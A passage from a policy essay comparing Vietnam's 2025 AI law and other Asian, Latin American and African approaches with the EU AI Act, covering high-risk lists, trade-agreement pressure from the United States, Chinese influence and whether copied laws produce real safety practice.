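Removing the "unacceptable" level changed little, because most of the acts in it reappear in the list of prohibited acts. The other cuts matter more. The duties on general-purpose models would have fallen mainly on foreign companies, and the October draft covered services provided from abroad that affected people in Vietnam, much as the AI Act covers output used in the EU.

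Vietnam's final law still uses European terms such as provider, deployer and conformity assessment. It adds a separate role for the developer, who builds or trains a system, while the provider offers the system under its own name. According to MediaLaws, this suits Vietnamese business groups in which one company develops a medical AI system and a sister company runs the hospitals that use it.

### What Vietnam bans and what it lists as high-risk

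Vietnam prohibits deceptive manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable groups in terms close to the AI Act's. Its list of prohibitions leaves out social scoring, the scraping of faces from the internet and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, all of which the EU bans. It adds two broad prohibitions, on using AI for anything already illegal and on falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety.

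Vietnam's prime minister decides which AI systems are high-risk. The government's first list, which took effect on 15 August 2026, has 46 entries. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) counts 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in health care and banking, and one in the courts. Only listed systems carry the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Recruitment isn't on the list, so software that rejects job applicants has no high-risk duties in Vietnam, though it will in the EU. Both health care entries cover surgical robots, so systems that read medical scans are also excluded.

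Many entries also apply only when no person reviews the system's output. Under LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a credit-scoring system is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves that decision, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank. A lender could therefore avoid the high-risk duties by having an officer approve whatever the model recommends, even if the officer approves hundreds of decisions a day and never disagrees. Loans below the threshold are exempt even without an officer, which probably affects poorer borrowers most, since they take out the smallest loans. The EU's AI Act has no minimum loan size, and a system that scores people's creditworthiness remains high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

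The list also allows some uses that the EU bans. Vietnamese schools may monitor pupils with facial recognition, gaze tracking or data on their emotions, and the provider may assess such a system itself. The EU bans emotion recognition in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Vietnamese authorities may also use AI to classify people by ethnicity or religion and base administrative measures on the result, if an outside body certifies the system first. The EU prohibits inferring race or religious beliefs from biometric data. The Vietnamese certificate would confirm that the provider had managed the risks, checked its data and allowed for human oversight, but it wouldn't address whether the state should classify people by religion.

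Vietnam regulates ordinary chatbots and image generators more strictly than the EU does. It classes them as medium-risk if users could mistake them for a person or their output for something real. The provider must then prepare a classification dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting the system into use. The EU's transparency duties don't include notifying an authority.

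### Duties, foreign providers and fines

Vietnam gives providers of high-risk systems most of the duties in the EU AI Act, including risk management, data quality, technical files, logs and human oversight, but in softer wording. Data has to be good "within technical capacity", and providers keep files and logs only to the extent that assessments and inspections need them. Vietnam does not explicitly require accuracy, robustness or a quality management system, which was the most expensive item in the European cost estimates.

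Conformity assessment in Vietnam works much as it does in the EU. Providers assess 40 of the 46 systems themselves, and outside bodies must certify the other six. Four of those six concern ethnic and religious affairs, one is a surgical robot that adjusts its own treatment, and one is large-scale biometric identification for court cases. The EU also lets most Annex III providers assess themselves, so MediaLaws overstates the difference when it argues that Vietnam avoids the outside assessments that the EU requires for many high-risk systems.

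The laws differ more in these respects:

| | Vietnam | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign providers of high-risk systems | A contact point; a local presence or representative only if the system needs outside certification | An authorised representative in the EU |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours if urgent, otherwise five working days | Usually within 15 days |
| High-risk systems already in use | Must comply by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly |
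| Harm caused by a system that followed the rules | The deployer compensates the victim and can then claim from the provider or developer | No rule on compensation |
| Changes to the high-risk list | Made by the prime minister | Made by the Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |

Few foreign companies will need an office in Vietnam, since the stricter rule covers only six systems, most of which serve the state. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the government's implementing decree, number 142, doesn't settle how the rule on local presence applies to companies that sell online from abroad.

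Vietnam's compensation rule gives victims more than the AI Act does. If a surgical robot injures a patient even though the hospital followed every rule, the hospital has to pay, and it can't make the patient wait while it argues with the manufacturer. For high-risk systems, the law excuses the deployer only if the victim caused the harm intentionally or if there was force majeure or an emergency. Rohit Kumar, who heads a company that sells AI compliance services, told Le that Vietnam's approach is fault-based, but the text doesn't support that for high-risk systems. The rule doesn't help people harmed by recruitment tools, because recruitment isn't on the high-risk list.

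Vietnam has also set earlier deadlines than the EU. Its duties for high-risk AI will bind banks and hospitals three months before the EU's begin in December 2027. Whether companies take those deadlines seriously will depend partly on the fines, which the law leaves to the government to set. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports fines of up to VND 200 million, less than $8,000, for violations in the digital technology industry from 22 December 2026. It isn't clear that those fines cover the AI law, which replaced the AI chapter of the older digital technology law. Vietnam's fines for data protection violations can be much larger. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* reports fines of up to 5% of a company's revenue for breaking the rules on sending personal data abroad, and up to VND 3 billion for most other data protection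 violations.

### Industrial policy, Asian models and state control

Vietnamese officials name the foreign laws they used. Viet Nam News attributes the Vietnamese law's safeguards for high-risk systems to the EU and South Korea and compares its support for industry to Japan's. Tran Van Son, a Ministry of Science and Technology official, claimed the law is safer than South Korea's and promotes development as strongly as Japan's. South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, combines duties for "high-impact" AI with support for industry and low fines. Japan's 2025 act has no penalties for companies.

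Much of Vietnam's AI law aims to build an AI industry. It creates a national AI development fund and gives start-ups vouchers for computing power, data and Vietnamese language models. It also helps small companies pay for conformity assessments and provides free templates for the paperwork, which should reduce the fixed costs that might drive small suppliers out of the European market. Companies that test products in a regulatory sandbox can have some of their legal duties reduced or waived. The government has opened such a sandbox to Vietnamese generative AI (Viet Nam News, *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox*, 2026).

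Vietnam's AI law has a chapter on "national artificial intelligence sovereignty". It lets the prime minister require important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure, which may include private companies' facilities. The EU's AI Act has no such provision. The policy behind the chapter dates from a 2024 Communist Party resolution that made AI a driver of national development, according to Tilleke & Gibbins.

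The government also keeps much more discretion than the European Commission has. According to MediaLaws, 17 of the law's 35 articles leave details to later government rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology both promotes and supervises the AI industry, the same conflict of interest as in Ethiopia's AI institute. The law exempts systems used only for defence and security. MediaLaws reports that courts and prosecutors already use AI for predictive crime mapping, but no such system is among the 46.

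The ban on falsified content could have serious consequences for critics of the government. In December 2025 a court sentenced in his absence Le Trung Khoa, a journalist in Berlin, to 17 years in prison for material against the state, and the indictment cited deepfakes of party leaders. Le reports that AI companies could now be liable too if they fail to label such deepfakes properly. A newer data security law also forbids using AI to manipulate information against national security, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026).

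These provisions resemble China's rules, which ban AI content that endangers national security and make companies register AI services that could shape public opinion (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). But Vietnam's cybersecurity law already restricted speech against the state, so its drafters didn't need a Chinese model, and officials haven't named one.

### The ASEAN guide

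In 2023, EU officials tried to persuade Asian governments to adopt binding AI rules. Reuters reported in July that the EU and its member states had sent officials for talks with at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, and that most governments preferred to wait. By October, ASEAN was showing companies such as Meta, IBM and Google a draft of its own voluntary AI guide.

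ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. Its seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. The guide recommends measures for a company's internal governance, the role of people in AI-assisted decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with those affected.

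In its AI guide, ASEAN asks companies to match human involvement to the probability and severity of harm. A hospital might have doctors make every diagnosis with advice from an AI system, while an online shop might let its product recommendations run without review. Each company decides for itself how much human involvement is needed. The guide contains no bans, and nobody checks whether companies follow it. ASEAN published a supplement on generative AI in 2025.

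Most of this structure comes from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework of 2019, which uses the same four areas. Singapore, a country of six million people, has been more successful than the EU in getting other governments in the region to adopt its text, partly because the text imposed no obligations on them. ASEAN also works by consensus and has no equivalent of the European Commission to enforce a common law. Even Vietnam asks for less regionally than it does at home. At a legal forum in August 2026, its deputy prime minister called on ASEAN to develop principles for using AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026).

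### Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore

| Country | Guidance on AI | Steps towards a general AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Voluntary ethics guidelines | A draft with EU-style risk levels in 2022; new principles published for comment in 2025 |
| Malaysia | Voluntary national guidelines from 2024 | A bill in preparation, with a target of mid-2026 for the cabinet |
| Indonesia | A 2023 ministerial circular on ethics | Presidential regulations on ethics and a national roadmap, in preparation since 2025 |
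| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks since 2019 | None; binding rules for particular sectors and harms |

Thailand's AI proposals were initially close to the EU's approach but later moved away from it. The 2022 draft sorted AI by risk and would have banned some uses. The 2025 principles would let each sector's regulator decide which uses are high-risk, so the central bank, for example, could set the rules for lenders. European influence is more persistent in Thai data protection law. A bill in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026 would reorganise the legal grounds for using personal data to bring them closer to the GDPR's, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. However, it would also exempt anti-corruption agencies from the data protection act.

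Chee notes that Singapore combines voluntary frameworks with binding rules on specific problems. In 2024, for example, it banned deepfakes of election candidates without passing a general AI law. It also offers companies a free toolkit, AI Verify, for testing their systems against its principles.

Governments in the region can also act against an AI product under older laws. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because users were making sexual images of real people with it. Neither country had a general AI law, and the EU's specific ban on systems that make such images took effect nearly eleven months later. The blocks were crude and did nothing about images already in circulation, but they affected the product immediately.

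### Does the Philippines need an AI Act?

The Philippines has several AI bills before Congress, and the writer Yanro Ferrer thinks they are wrong to follow the EU's model. In Ferrer (2026), *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, published in June, he calls this "copying the wrong homework". He argues that the EU wrote its law for countries that develop the most advanced AI, while the Philippines mostly uses other countries' systems, so Congress would be regulating an AI economy the country doesn't have.

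Ferrer points to two harms that AI is already causing in the Philippines. The first is to jobs in outsourcing, such as customer service and data entry. The industry employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and produced 7.4% of the country's output, and he cites an International Labour Organization estimate that 89% of its jobs face a high risk of automation. The second is political deception. Senator Ronald Dela Rosa shared a deepfake video of students talking about the impeachment of Vice-President Sara Duterte, and defended it because he agreed with its message.

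The bills' sponsors argue that people need protection from AI wherever it comes from. Senator Pia Cayetano, who filed a bill in 2025 to create a national AI commission, presents regulation as a way to prevent harm while still encouraging useful AI. This answers part of Ferrer's argument well, because he misdescribes the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for, so they apply to a simple tool for sorting job applications as much as to an advanced model. A bad system can harm job applicants and borrowers even in a country that uses AI but doesn't develop it.

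Ferrer's argument is stronger on jobs and deepfakes. A Philippine copy of the AI Act wouldn't protect call centre workers, and its labelling duty would hardly have stopped a senator who didn't mind that the video was fake. The sponsors would also have to explain how a Philippine commission would enforce providers' duties when most providers are abroad, a problem Colombia also faces.

Philippine outsourcing firms with European clients may have to meet the AI Act's requirements under their contracts whatever Congress decides, so a national law would matter more to Filipinos who apply for jobs or loans at home than to these firms.

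### Vietnam and Singapore under the same trade pressure

Comparing Vietnam and Singapore helps test whether access to the EU market leads governments to copy the EU's AI law. Both trade heavily with the EU and have free trade agreements with it, Singapore's since 2019 and Vietnam's since 2020. Yet only Vietnam passed a general AI law, which neither agreement requires.

Digital exports probably do not explain why Vietnam passed an AI law before Singapore. More than half of Singapore's services trade with the EU is delivered digitally, according to the European Commission, while Vietnam mainly sells Europe phones, electronics, shoes, clothes and coffee.

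MediaLaws still sees a commercial motive in Vietnam, arguing that a formal, enforceable AI law helps the country appear a reliable trade partner under its agreement with the EU. This is possible, but a ministry trying to impress Brussels would have had reason to keep the independent commission, the revenue-based fines and the duties on powerful models, all of which Vietnam dropped during drafting. The timing also fits domestic politics better, since the law came five years after the trade agreement and one year after the party's resolution on technology.

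Article 32, which encourages international cooperation on recognising conformity assessments, is the one clause with an obvious use for exporters. The EU's AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU to carry out its third-party assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU, and similar procedures in Vietnam would make such an agreement easier to negotiate. An agreement could save a Vietnamese manufacturer the cost of a European assessor, but it would not reduce costs for systems that providers assess themselves.

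Competition for investment may have mattered more than sales to Europe. MediaLaws notes that Vietnam competes with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand for high-tech investors, and that a formal law gives investors predictable rules. But the companies it lists as investing in Vietnam, including NVIDIA and Qualcomm, are American, and an industry group representing Google and Meta warned that Vietnam's rapid timetable could deter companies from entering the market. Other governments in the region also have to consider the United States. Malaysia, for example, signed a trade agreement with it in October 2025.

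Vietnam could nevertheless spread European ideas further than the EU has directly. MediaLaws expects Vietnam's model to appeal to neighbouring governments because it requires less administrative capacity than the AI Act and leaves the executive more freedom. Data protection laws often spread between neighbours in this way. A government that copied Vietnam would adopt the European risk levels and vocabulary, but its prime minister could change the list of high-risk systems without parliamentary approval.

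## What draws governments away from the EU model?

In late 2025, Vietnam was negotiating a trade deal with the United States while it cut the obligations for powerful AI models from its draft law. Malaysia signed such a deal that October, while still preparing its own AI bill. The EU does not reward governments for copying the AI Act, but the United States can impose tariffs on the shoes and clothing of countries that displease it. Chinese technology, competition for investment and the EU's own doubts about its rules could also pull governments away from the European model. These pressures are easy to identify, but showing that any of them changed an AI law is much harder.

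### What the American trade agreements forbid

By August 2026 the United States had concluded Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with ten partners, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a comparison by CCIA, an American technology lobby group. The partners include Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia and four Latin American countries, but no African country. All ten promised not to discriminate against American digital products, and nine made the same promise for digital services.

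The main text of Malaysia's agreement, which appears in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia*, has no clause on AI law. Four of its articles would still limit one:

| Article | What Malaysia promised | Effect on an EU-style AI law |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | To admit American goods that meet US or international standards without further conformity assessment | No extra AI check on American medical devices or machines |
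| 3.2 | Not to discriminate against American digital services | Equal duties for everybody are safe; duties on the largest models might not be |
| 3.3 | To consult Washington before a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" | Could cover a deal with the EU, but not the copying of a law |
| 3.4 | Not to demand source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business | Regulators can still demand code for a specific investigation |

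Article 2.2 would do the most to block a copy of the AI Act, because the EU regulates AI in products through checks before sale. The article covers goods, however, so Malaysia could probably still regulate a credit-scoring service that an American company sells online.

A footnote to Article 3.2 preserves Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, which should protect most AI rules. A duty that applied only to the largest models would be riskier, because many of their makers are American and the US government could call the duty discriminatory. Malaysia could reasonably reply that the agreement bans digital taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact", but Article 3.2 doesn't include those words.

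Critics in Malaysia worried most about the duty to consult. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that "shall consult" doesn't oblige the country to accept American decisions (Twentytwo13, *'Shall consult' doesn't mean Malaysia bound to accept US decisions*, 2025). He was right about Article 3.3, but under Article 5.3 the United States could end the deal and restore the higher tariff if Malaysia signed a free trade agreement that harmed essential American interests and consultations failed.

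Other provisions in the agreements target rules that directly cost American companies money. Malaysia promised to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6% of their local revenue into a domestic fund. Cambodia promised not to introduce a digital competition regime that unreasonably restricts American commerce. That promise is much more likely to rule out a copy of the EU's competition rules for large platforms than a copy of the AI Act.

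### Did the clauses survive the Supreme Court?

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind President Trump's worldwide tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had made its promises in return for relief from those tariffs. CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" on 15 March, that the government walked this back the next day, and that it confirmed his statement on 17 March.

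RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) reports that neither side had sent a formal notice of termination. Notice may not have been necessary, because the agreement was to take effect 60 days after both governments confirmed they had completed their legal procedures, and Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia never ratified it. Its digital clauses therefore never became binding.

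The other agreements in the region are also unfinished. Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described Indonesia's as "proposed" in October. Thailand and the United States announced in November that they had substantially concluded theirs but did not publish the tariff rates, covered products or start date, according to Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026).

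The tariff threat soon returned under other laws. In July, the United States imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners (Seow, *US unveils new tariffs on 60 partners as Trump rebuilds trade agenda*, 2026). In November, it proposed more for 14 of them, citing excess industrial capacity. Vietnam could face 35%, the highest rate in Southeast Asia (Reuters, *Vietnam seeks US trade deal as tariffs threaten clothing, footwear exports*, 2026). Johari now wants Washington to honour the 19% ceiling in the deal he had declared void, and says Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early (Malaysiakini, *'You promised us 19pct'*, 2026).

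Malaysia kept preparing its AI bill after signing, which suggests that these deals don't stop a government from planning an AI law. American influence is more plausible in Vietnam, where several of the provisions the government cut from its draft in late 2025 would have mainly affected American companies. The trade talks had already started by then, but companies were also lobbying against the draft, and no Vietnamese official appears to have linked the cuts to the talks.

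### Brazil's response to a 25% tariff

The United States put more direct pressure on Brazil. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into six areas of Brazilian policy, including digital trade. The investigation ended a year later with a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods (USTR, 2026). In its announcement, USTR accused Brazil of punishing American technology companies "for refusing to censor political speech" but didn't mention the AI bill.

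The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil's Acts, Policies, and Practices* reports that the U.S. Trade Representative had listed Brazil's European-style data protection law as a trade barrier in several annual reports, and that American companies also objected to a proposed law on digital platforms.

Brazil didn't retreat on either subject. In January 2026, halfway through the investigation, it exchanged adequacy decisions with the EU. In early December, more than four months after the tariff, the Chamber of Deputies passed its bill to stop large platforms favouring their own products.

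The reported causes of the delay to Brazil's AI bill were domestic, although the vote planned for 27 May fell through five days before the US Trade Representative formally found Brazil's practices unreasonable. Brazilians who want to depart from the EU model also have their own reasons. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reviewed the 12 hearings that the Chamber's special committee held between May and September 2025 and saw a Brazilian path emerging that differed from both American self-regulation and the more centralised European model.

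### Does Chinese AI come with Chinese rules?

China offers other governments principles, models and equipment. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The initiative stresses national sovereignty and a bigger role for developing countries. It recommends managing AI by level of risk but doesn't call for a particular law, so a government could follow it and still copy the outline of the AI Act.

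Chinese AI models can spread the effects of some Chinese rules abroad. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download and change it. Using it doesn't put a developer in Nairobi under Chinese law. But companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to meet that requirement may also avoid questions about Tiananmen Square when people use it in Kenya. This resembles the de facto Brussels Effect, because the company trains one model for the whole world. It affects what Kenyans can learn from a chatbot about Chinese politics, but not whether lenders have to explain why they reject loan applications.

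Downloadable models also make the AI Act harder to copy. The Act exempts developers of most openly released models from providing documentation to companies that build on them. A Colombian regulator that wanted to require more would have to pursue a company in Hangzhou that may have no office or contracts in Colombia.

Chinese companies also build data centres and telecoms networks abroad. A government that buys them may depend on the supplier for years, but the purchase doesn't commit it to any rules on recruitment or credit scoring. The United States attached more explicit conditions to technology. Its agreement with Malaysia would have required Malaysia to align with all American export controls and stop Malaysian companies from undermining them.

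Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that DeepSeek's success made China less interested in regulatory cooperation. He also notes that Bradford sees the Chinese model gaining ground mainly outside democracies. Vietnam fits that description best, but the speech restrictions in its AI law follow earlier Vietnamese law, so it is hard to attribute any AI law in the three regions to China.

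### The contest for investment

Chile provides the best evidence that competition for investment can change a bill. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, cited investment as a reason to move away from the European-style bill and then filed a lighter substitute. But the change of president in March explains the timing just as well, because a government that wants less bureaucracy might have rewritten the bill anyway.

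Anda Bologa, a researcher at CEPA, argues that money and talent may move to more permissive countries because the AI Act imposes heavy costs before a product launches, while Britain and Japan let companies release a product and adjust it later. She overstates the costs when she writes that start-ups must pay auditors before launching anything, since few AI systems need an outside assessor. She also gives no investment figures.

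The case for a weaker AI law depends on the kind of investor a government hopes to attract. An EU-style law applies to systems sold or used in a country, wherever their makers are. If Chile adopted one, a company that built a data centre there to serve customers in the United States would have few duties under it, and would probably care more about electricity, land and taxes. A minister who wants data centres therefore has little to gain from a weaker law, though she may still believe that it sends a useful signal. An American company that sells recruitment software to Chilean employers would have to comply even if it invested in Peru instead. Local start-ups have the most to lose from an EU-style law because they usually sell at home first.

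Governments can compete for investment and still have an AI law. In South Korea, according to CEPA, developers of "high-impact" AI only file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. Fines are capped at ₩30 million (about €21,000), and the law comes with tax breaks and research money. Vietnam drew on this model, which let it regulate AI while courting investors.

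### Has the EU's delay given others a reason to wait?

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, before they had started to apply. No lawmaker in the three regions appears to have publicly cited the delay as a reason to wait or to soften a bill, though they could fairly ask why they should hurry to adopt rules that Europe isn't ready to enforce.

Chile's government and Kenya's senators both turned against European-style bills within months of the EU's delay, but they cited investment and the cost to local developers rather than the delay. Vietnam kept deadlines that fall before the EU's.

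The delay may have had an unacknowledged influence. Raposo notes that the EU presented its amendment as "simplification", "burden reduction" and a way of protecting competitiveness. Opponents of AI laws in Santiago and Nairobi make similar arguments, which are harder for supporters to dismiss when the EU makes them too.

American pressure may have had its clearest effect on the EU itself. Crum wrote in August 2025 that American pushback, together with complaints from European companies and politicians, had led the European Commission to consider pausing the AI Act. The EU then delayed it, but the standards were also late, which could explain the delay too, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed.

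### Few imitators so far

Bologa's article for CEPA concludes that the AI Act has inspired few other countries. She finds that Peru's laws echo it and that Canada and Brazil are drafting similar frameworks, while Britain, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and Australia prefer lighter rules. Drawing on legal scholars and her own analysis, she gives three explanations: the Act is complicated, the EU adopted it before international efforts had settled on common principles, and compliance costs come early.

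Her count needs updating. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament. She doesn't include Vietnam, and drafts in Ethiopia, Angola and Colombia also have European features. Her conclusion fits enacted laws better than drafts. Of the countries discussed here from the three regions, only Peru and Vietnam have general AI rules in force, and both adopted softer versions of the EU model.

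In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) expected the Act to have some influence abroad but less than the GDPR. He separates friction (conditions that make the Act hard to spread) from active resistance. One source of friction is that the Act isn't always the strictest law, which weakens one of Bradford's five conditions. Brazil's bill, for example, includes a right to human review, so a company that complied with the Act would still have more to do in Brazil. Another is that many countries lack the experts to apply the rules on high-risk systems.

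Almada wrote in March 2025 that resistance to the EU model can come from companies that would rather make a separate product for Europe, or from lawmakers who want a local solution or prefer another ally's approach. Kenya's senators and Chile's science minister later raised objections that fit his account well. He also noted that laws can differ and still share concepts, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system, which makes it easier for regulators to understand each other. But if every country relies on the same concepts, they could all make the same mistake.

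Crum argues that the Act is better understood as one experiment among several. He draws on experimentalist governance, a theory in which independent governments face the same problem without knowing which rules work, so they watch one another and copy selectively. On this view, the EU also learns from others. His first main reason is that companies can easily adapt AI products for different markets, so the de facto effect should be weaker than it was for internet platforms. His second is that most of the Act consists of procedures whose content depends on later standards. He counts 44 of its 113 articles on high-risk systems and only one on prohibited uses. He expects foreign lawmakers to copy the prohibitions most readily because they are specific.

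The Latin American bills support that last prediction, since they follow Europe most closely in their bans. There is less evidence that governments are learning from results. The EU's high-risk duties haven't begun, so there are no results to learn from, and lawmakers in Bogotá or Addis Ababa have copied an untested design. The EU may have learned from Indonesia and Malaysia, which acted against Grok's sexual images of real people before the EU's ban on such systems took effect. But Grok's users were making images of Europeans too, so the EU had little need of the two countries' example.

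The best reply to all three is that laws take years to spread. Bologa herself accepts that the Act could still gain momentum, especially if a scandal sent politicians looking for a ready-made text. Data protection law gives some idea of the time involved:

| EU law | Later law elsewhere | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Directive, 1995 | Argentina, 2000 | 5 |
| Data Protection Directive, 1995 | Uruguay, 2008 | 13 |
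| GDPR, 2016 | Brazil, 2018 | 2 |
| GDPR, 2016 | Kenya, 2019 | 3 |
| AI Act, 2024 | Peru (decree), 2025 | 1 |
| AI Act, 2024 | Vietnam, 2025 | 1 |

By this measure the AI Act isn't slow. The GDPR is also a demanding comparison, because it revised a model that other countries had been copying for two decades. The Directive is a fairer one, since both it and the AI Act were the EU's first general law in their field. The AI Act was two and a half years old in December 2026. When the Directive was that old, in the spring of 1998, a critic could have said that it had few imitators, and Argentina didn't pass its law until more than two years later.

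The comparison is less encouraging in two other ways. Argentina had the prospect of an adequacy decision, which has no equivalent for AI. Lawmakers in 2000 also had fewer alternatives to the European text, while today they can borrow from South Korea, Japan or Singapore. Because the EU has delayed its high-risk rules, a parliament that wants to see how they work before copying them will have to wait until at least 2028, and by then South Korea's law will have been in force for two years.

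## Does copying the AI Act make AI safer, or only produce documents?

Peru and Vietnam have had general AI rules in force for less than a year, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether a copied AI law makes people safer. But researchers can check whether the copied laws, and the institutions responsible for them, have what is needed to change conduct.

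### What a safety norm would look like

A country has a safety norm for AI if organisations routinely test systems before using them, report failures, and change or withdraw systems that do harm. Each of these practices has a paper version that could satisfy a careless inspector. For a lender that uses AI to score loan applicants, the difference would look like this:

| Practice | In substance | On paper |
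|---|---|---|
| Test before use | The lender tries the model on local borrowers against a limit it set in advance, and delays the launch if the model fails | A file states that the lender tested the model, but gives no limit |
| Report failures | The lender tells a named authority by a deadline, and the authority warns other lenders | The law asks for "prompt" reports, and nobody reads them |
| Change or withdraw | The lender fixes the model or switches it off, and somebody checks the result | The lender writes a plan for corrective action and keeps using the model |

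Suppose a lender in Accra tests a model on the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who repaid earlier loans, and finds that the model would have rejected 100 of the men and 180 of the women. If the lender hasn't decided beforehand how large a gap it will accept, it can record the difference of eight percentage points, call it tolerable and launch the model anyway. Even an honest test would leave out the people the lender refused in the past, including any it refused unfairly, because it has no repayment records for them.

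Reporting duties are easier to judge from the text of a law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, break such a duty into four parts: who receives the report, which events trigger it, how soon it is due, and what happens to a company that doesn't send one. If any part is missing, an authority can't enforce the duty in practice. The GDPR's rule on data breaches has all four, while Vietnam's AI law leaves the consequences of not reporting to later government rules.

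Companies may also follow a rule only because breaking it is expensive. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) criticises Bradford for treating companies' compliance as approval of European values, noting that Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and had received more than €2.5 billion in GDPR fines. A lender's motives matter little to a loan applicant as long as the lender tests its model, but one that tests only for fear of a fine will probably stop once it learns that the authority has never fined anybody.

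### Isomorphic mimicry

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) describe in *Looking Like a State* how states adopt the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the fact that their own don't work. They call this isomorphic mimicry. "Isomorphic" means having the same shape, and "mimicry" comes from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one.

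*Building State Capability* (2017), by the same researchers, describes two conditions under which this happens. First, the system is closed to new ideas and new organisations. A bad restaurant loses customers to a better one, but a country usually has only one police force and one data protection authority, so no competitor exposes their failings. Second, governments and donors judge a reform by whether it follows an accepted agenda, not by its results. They count budgets, training courses and new procedures because these are easy to count.

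One of their examples is a courthouse that donors helped build in the Solomon Islands after the violence of the early 2000s. It was well designed, environmentally friendly and completed with few setbacks, but people seldom use it. A police station less than two blocks away has a backlog of hundreds of cases, most of which don't need a courthouse.

Both conditions fit AI regulation closely. A country will normally have one lead AI authority. Governments also can't yet judge a European-style AI law by its results, so they can only count strategies, bills and agencies, as most surveys of AI policy do. The researchers describe another trap, in which officials define a problem as the lack of a particular solution. If officials define the problem as having no AI law, passing one counts as solving it, regardless of what lenders and hospitals do afterwards.

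*Building State Capability* also borrows a distinction between three pressures to imitate from the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. Outsiders may force a country to copy, professionals may regard a model as best practice, or officials may copy what others do. The EU does not force any country to copy the AI Act. The African Union listed the Act as an example of best practice, which fits the second pressure, and the drafts in Ethiopia and Angola could reflect the second or the third.

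The theory doesn't show that a copied law must be ineffective. India and Singapore both took company rules from Britain, and few investors would say that Singapore's corporate governance exists only on paper. It is also easier to recognize mimicry after an institution fails than to predict which copies will fail. Still, the theory gives a good reason not to treat a new law or agency as evidence of safety.

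*Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) also suggests that a copied law can do damage. It describes "premature load bearing", in which unrealistic demands put so much stress on a weak administration that it becomes weaker still. If Kenya's small data protection authority had been required to help apply the country's broad AI bill, its work on ordinary privacy complaints might have suffered.

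### What the AI Act relies on in Europe

The AI Act's text does only part of the work. It leaves the rest to four kinds of institution, which a country doesn't get by copying the text:

| Institution | Its job in the EU | Possible substitute elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | Turn general duties into steps a company can follow | European or international standards |
| Assessment bodies | Certify systems that their providers may not assess alone | Foreign certificates, or auditors that an existing regulator approves |
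| Market surveillance authorities | Inspect systems and order companies to correct or withdraw them | Central banks, data protection authorities and other existing regulators |
| Courts | Interpret the duties and review what the authorities do | The country's own courts |

Standards are the easiest part of the EU's system to borrow. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Act as product safety legislation that relies heavily on standards from European bodies. Kenya's parliament could decide that any system meeting a European standard also meets Kenyan law. But most of those standards are unfinished, so a country that copied the Act today would get the general duties without the detail. Even a finished standard would only give a lender a method for testing its model, and the lender would still need Kenyan data to test it on.

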